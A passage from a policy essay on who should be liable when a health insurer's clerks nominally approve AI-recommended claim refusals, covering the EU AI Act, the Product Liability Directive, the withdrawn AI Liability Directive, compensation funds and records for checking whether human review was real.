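The insurer chose the quota, could have changed it at any time and kept the money it saved. Making it liable would give it a reason to hire more clerks, which it doesn't have if only the clerk has to pay. Suppose the software recommends 150 refusals a day and 1% of them, or 1.5 a day, are wrong. One clerk with 300 claims catches none. Ten clerks with 30 claims each would have 16 minutes per claim and might catch 1.2 of the 1.5. If a clerk costs €200 a day, the nine extra clerks cost €1,800, or €1,500 for each wrongful refusal they prevent. An insurer that expects a wrongful refusal to cost it more than €1,500 saves money by hiring them.

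The calculation also shows why deployer liability may be too weak. If only one patient in ten claims compensation, the average award would have to exceed €15,000 to have the same effect. It would have to be higher still because each wrongful refusal that nobody challenges saves the insurer the price of the treatment.

We can hold the insurer responsible for setting up a workable review even if it relied on the manufacturer's figures for accuracy and had no means of inspecting the software. It can plant mistakes to find out whether its clerks catch them, and if the manufacturer's figures were false, it can try to recover its losses from the manufacturer. The insurer might object that its old assessors also made mistakes, and that companies will give up useful software if they have to answer for every error. But we can hold it responsible for the review without blaming it for every mistake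 that a careful reviewer makes.

The EU's AI Act imposes roughly this kind of duty on deployers of "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in certain regulated products and in listed uses such as hiring. Under Article 26 (reproduced in full in the European Commission's *Article 26*), deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs. These duties cover most of the conditions for a real approval, but they don't explicitly include time. A court could decide that "support" includes enough time to read the file. The insurer would reply that the same article leaves it free to organise its own resources.

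Article 14 requires manufacturers, which the Act calls providers, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the wording quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the design must enable overseers to understand the system's limitations and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the experiments described earlier, doctors who had taken a course on AI's failures still followed wrong advice, which supports their argument. A warning on the clerk's screen would satisfy the word "aware" without changing the quota.

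None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation in force since July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it sufficiently.

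Even after these dates, Article 26 might not apply to our insurer. The Act's list includes software for risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but it doesn't mention claims handling. If the insurer did break Article 26, a regulator could fine it, but the Act itself would give the patient no compensation.

### The manufacturer

A patient who sues the manufacturer under product liability law has to show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, not who decided or who was careless. The manufacturer can correct the software for all its customers at once and include the cost of insurance in the price. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act similarly makes a company answer for how a self-driving car behaves.

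The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), extends this kind of liability to software, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. Member states must also write it into national law by that date, but Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

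Several of the rules are directly relevant to nominal approval. The explanatory recitals are from the adopted text of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024).

- **Other people's failures.** If a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage, the manufacturer still owes the injured person the full amount. It can't pay the patient less because the clerk didn't read the file.
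- **Foreseeable inattention.** Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which according to the recitals includes foreseeable lapses of concentration. Warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe.
- **Learned behaviour.** A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. The maker of Matthias's lift would therefore be liable for an injury that the lift's learning caused, even if nobody was morally responsible for it.
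- **Contracts.** A manufacturer can't exclude or cap its liability to the injured person, so a $200 limit like the one in Doctronic's terms of service would have no effect on such a claim.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. The patient must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules, for example by lacking a legally required log. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely, without explaining how the AI works. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions.

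Manufacturers can object that a wrong answer isn't the same as a defect. Software that wrongly refuses one claim in 100 may be more accurate than the assessors it replaced, and the directive requires only the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The manufacturer doesn't decide how many clerks the insurer employs, but it does design the screen. It could show the policy and the medical letter before the words "not covered", or make the software stop accepting approvals that come too quickly. If it sells the software on the basis that a person will check every result, it should test whether people can do that.

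Our patient would have an uncertain case. Becoming much sicker is a personal injury, which the directive covers. The unpaid bill alone would not be enough, because pure economic loss doesn't trigger liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that lose their users' money. Discrimination doesn't trigger liability either. The manufacturer could argue that software for checking insurance policies has nothing to do with safety. It could also argue that the patient was partly at fault for putting off the treatment instead of appealing, which might reduce the compensation.

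The insurer would count as the manufacturer if it had developed the software for its own use, or if it had substantially modified someone else's software and then put it into service. But raising the quota from 30 claims to 300 changes only how people use the software, so the decision that did most to make the approval nominal falls outside the directive.

### A law that Europe dropped

National law still governs claims against careless deployers. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made some of these claims easier to win. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Courts would also have presumed that a company's breach of a relevant duty of care influenced the AI's output if the claimant proved the breach and it had probably had that effect.

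This would probably not have helped our patient, because the proposal excluded cases in which a human assessed the situation and then acted, considering the AI's output only as advice. The Commission reasoned that in such cases an AI system makes it no harder to prove who caused the damage. The insurer would have said that its clerk assessed the claim, and the patient would have replied that nobody did. The court would have had to settle whether the approval was a decision before it could determine whether the directive applied.

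The presumption also covered the wrong link. It connected a company's fault to the AI's output, but the quota affected only the clerk's chance of noticing that the output was wrong.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that it had cited "no foreseeable agreement". One of the European Parliament's own committees had called the law premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's history of the file, *AI liability directive*.

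A year later the Parliament was arguing about it again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable for harm like other manufacturers, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Her answer is incomplete because the Act doesn't compensate anyone. Reviving the 2022 text wouldn't be enough either. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the renewed interest to AI agents that caused trouble outside their developers' tests. A law written with such agents in mind could easily overlook software that only advises a clerk.

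### Shared liability and compensation funds

If the clerk, the insurer and the manufacturer all contributed to the refusal, it seems fair to divide the cost among them, as the Miami jury did with Tesla and the driver. If a court valued the patient's injury at €100,000 and held the insurer 60% responsible, the manufacturer 30% and the clerk 10%, they would pay €60,000, €30,000 and €10,000 respectively. These shares would be rough estimates, but holding one party responsible for the full amount would also be imprecise.

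Dividing liability can leave the patient worse off. If each party owes only its own share and the manufacturer is bankrupt, the patient loses €30,000. The patient may also have to prove a separate case against each party. Many legal systems solve this with joint and several liability, under which the patient can collect the full amount from any liable party, and that party then tries to recover the others' shares. The Product Liability Directive requires member states to allow joint and several liability among manufacturers and others in the supply chain. An insurer that only uses the software isn't part of that chain, so national law determines whether the manufacturer can recover the insurer's 60%.

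A compensation fund would spare the patient the lawsuit. Companies that use AI to decide claims might pay into it, and it would compensate anyone injured by a wrongful refusal, whoever was to blame. Some EU countries already have schemes for people harmed by medicines that weren't defective. The Product Liability Directive allows countries to set up funds, preferably without public money, for victims of defective products when nobody can be held liable or the liable companies are insolvent.

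However, a fund can give insurers less financial reason to be careful. If every insurer pays the same contribution, one that gives its clerks 96 seconds pays no more than one that gives them 16 minutes. The fund could charge more to insurers whose clerks miss more planted errors, or sue those that were grossly negligent, but then it would have to investigate how they work. The patient also wouldn't learn from the fund why the insurer refused the claim. A fund is most useful as a guarantee that the patient gets paid while others investigate.

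### A rule in two parts

None of the four answers works well in every case. A two-part rule could instead make whoever decides responsible for the decision, and whoever arranges the approval responsible for whether the approver could actually decide. The second part applies Porter and colleagues' general point about roles, that a duty should be achievable.

| Case | Who answers for the refusal | Who answers for the approval process |
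|---|---|---|
| The clerk has 96 seconds and signs unread | The insurer | The insurer |
| The clerk has an hour, reads the file and misjudges it | The clerk | Nobody has failed |
| The clerk has an hour, but the software hides a crucial letter | Nobody made this mistake knowingly | The manufacturer, and the insurer if it could have noticed |
| The insurer sends refusals automatically | The insurer | There is no approval |

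In the first case, nobody at the insurer judged this claim, so the first part of the rule alone would leave a responsibility gap. The rule must therefore add that anyone who arranges an approval that can't be a decision also answers for the results. By making a real check impossible, the insurer adopted the software's recommendations as its own.

Even then, the clerk bears some responsibility. A clerk who knows the checks are a sham can usually tell a supervisor, and could answer for not doing so. But staying silent is a smaller failure than wrongly refusing a patient's treatment, and it would be wrong to punish the clerk as if they were the same.

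The rule covers who should explain the refusal and take the blame, but someone else may owe compensation. In the second case, the clerk should explain the mistake, while the insurer should normally pay for it because it employs the clerk and can afford to.

Insurers could respond by abolishing the approval step, so that there is no approver to hold responsible. That would often be an improvement, because the insurer would answer for every refusal and could no longer blame a clerk, and patients would know that no human had reviewed their case. In Europe, the insurer would also have to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. Where patients have a right to a human decision, insurers couldn't do this.

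Identifying the arranger is harder. The manager set the quota, but perhaps the board had cut the budget and a consultant had recommended the number. This is the problem of many hands again, one level up. Thompson's remedy of putting a particular person in charge of the process would help if that person had the power to lower the quota. Without that power, they would become another crumple zone. In the armed forces, the commander already has this power, so a commander who allowed 20 seconds per target would answer for that choice even if command responsibility didn't apply.

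### An approver who was free to refuse and did not look

Suppose another clerk has 30 claims a day, good training and a manager who never penalises anyone for overruling the software. The clerk signs a wrongful refusal without opening the file. Someone who has a duty to decide and a fair opportunity to do it should answer for failing to decide. Taken literally, the first part of the rule would let the clerk off because the clerk decided nothing, and that would reward people for not doing their jobs.

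A clerk who approves the software's recommendation without opening the file is arguably more blameworthy than one who reads the file and gets it wrong. Many people make honest mistakes with difficult claims, but opening the file takes only a click. The software's usual accuracy is no excuse, because the insurer employs the clerk to catch its mistakes.

But the insurer may share the blame, because people given enough time may still not look. In Anthropic's test, most people failed to block a dangerous command shown on their screen. An employer that knows this and still relies on one bored person to catch every error has arranged the approval badly, even if it pressured no one.

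Comparing clerks can help separate the two failures. Suppose the insurer plants 20 errors in each clerk's queue. If most clerks catch about 16 and this one catches five, the problem is almost certainly with this clerk. Someone who normally catches 80% would catch so few by chance less than once in a million tries, assuming the errors are independent and equally hard. If everyone catches about five, the insurer has given its staff a job that people do badly, and once it has seen the figures, it can't claim that later misses were unexpected.

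The second result doesn't excuse the clerk entirely. "Everyone else does it too" is a poor defence when the clerk had plenty of time to open the patient's file, which was one click away. Both the clerk and the insurer can be fully to blame for their own failures, because blame, unlike compensation, doesn't have to add up to 100%.

### Records and how to game them

To apply the rule, an investigator would need evidence of what the approver did and what the organisation enabled the approver to do. A company that knows which records investigators check will be tempted to improve those records without improving its approvals.

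| Record | What it can show | How to game it | A check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on each file and pages opened | Whether the clerk could have read the evidence | Leave files open, or scroll through them unread | Compare the time with the length of the file |
| The clerk's own answer, entered before the recommendation appears | Whether the clerk formed a view | Always enter "refuse", or guess | See whether the answers are better than chance |
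| Written reasons | Whether the clerk can justify the result | Have the software write them | Ask the clerk to explain a few in person |
| Planted errors | Whether the clerk catches mistakes | Plant obvious ones, or warn the clerks | Let an outsider choose them |
| Quotas, staffing and discipline | Whether the clerk was free to take time and refuse | Drop the written quota but dismiss the slowest clerks | Compare overrides with later promotions and dismissals |

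No single record proves that someone made a decision. A clerk might spend ten minutes on a file while thinking about something else. But it is difficult to fake all five consistently, and a company that tried would leave evidence of bad faith.

Current law would let an insurer delete some of this evidence. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to keep a system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. An insurer that kept its logs for only six months might have deleted them before the patient found a lawyer. The directive also doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties, so a patient who sued only the manufacturer couldn't use it to obtain the insurer's staffing records. The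 withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies that used a high-risk system to disclose some evidence, even if the patient wasn't suing them.

The records an organisation keeps also matter. Software logs the clerk's clicks automatically, while the reason for a quota may exist only in a manager's memory. An investigator who has only the click log will see that the clerk signed a refusal in three seconds, and will probably blame the clerk. Organisations should therefore have to keep both kinds of record for as long as patients can sue. If either kind is missing, courts could presume that the approval was nominal unless the organisation proves otherwise.
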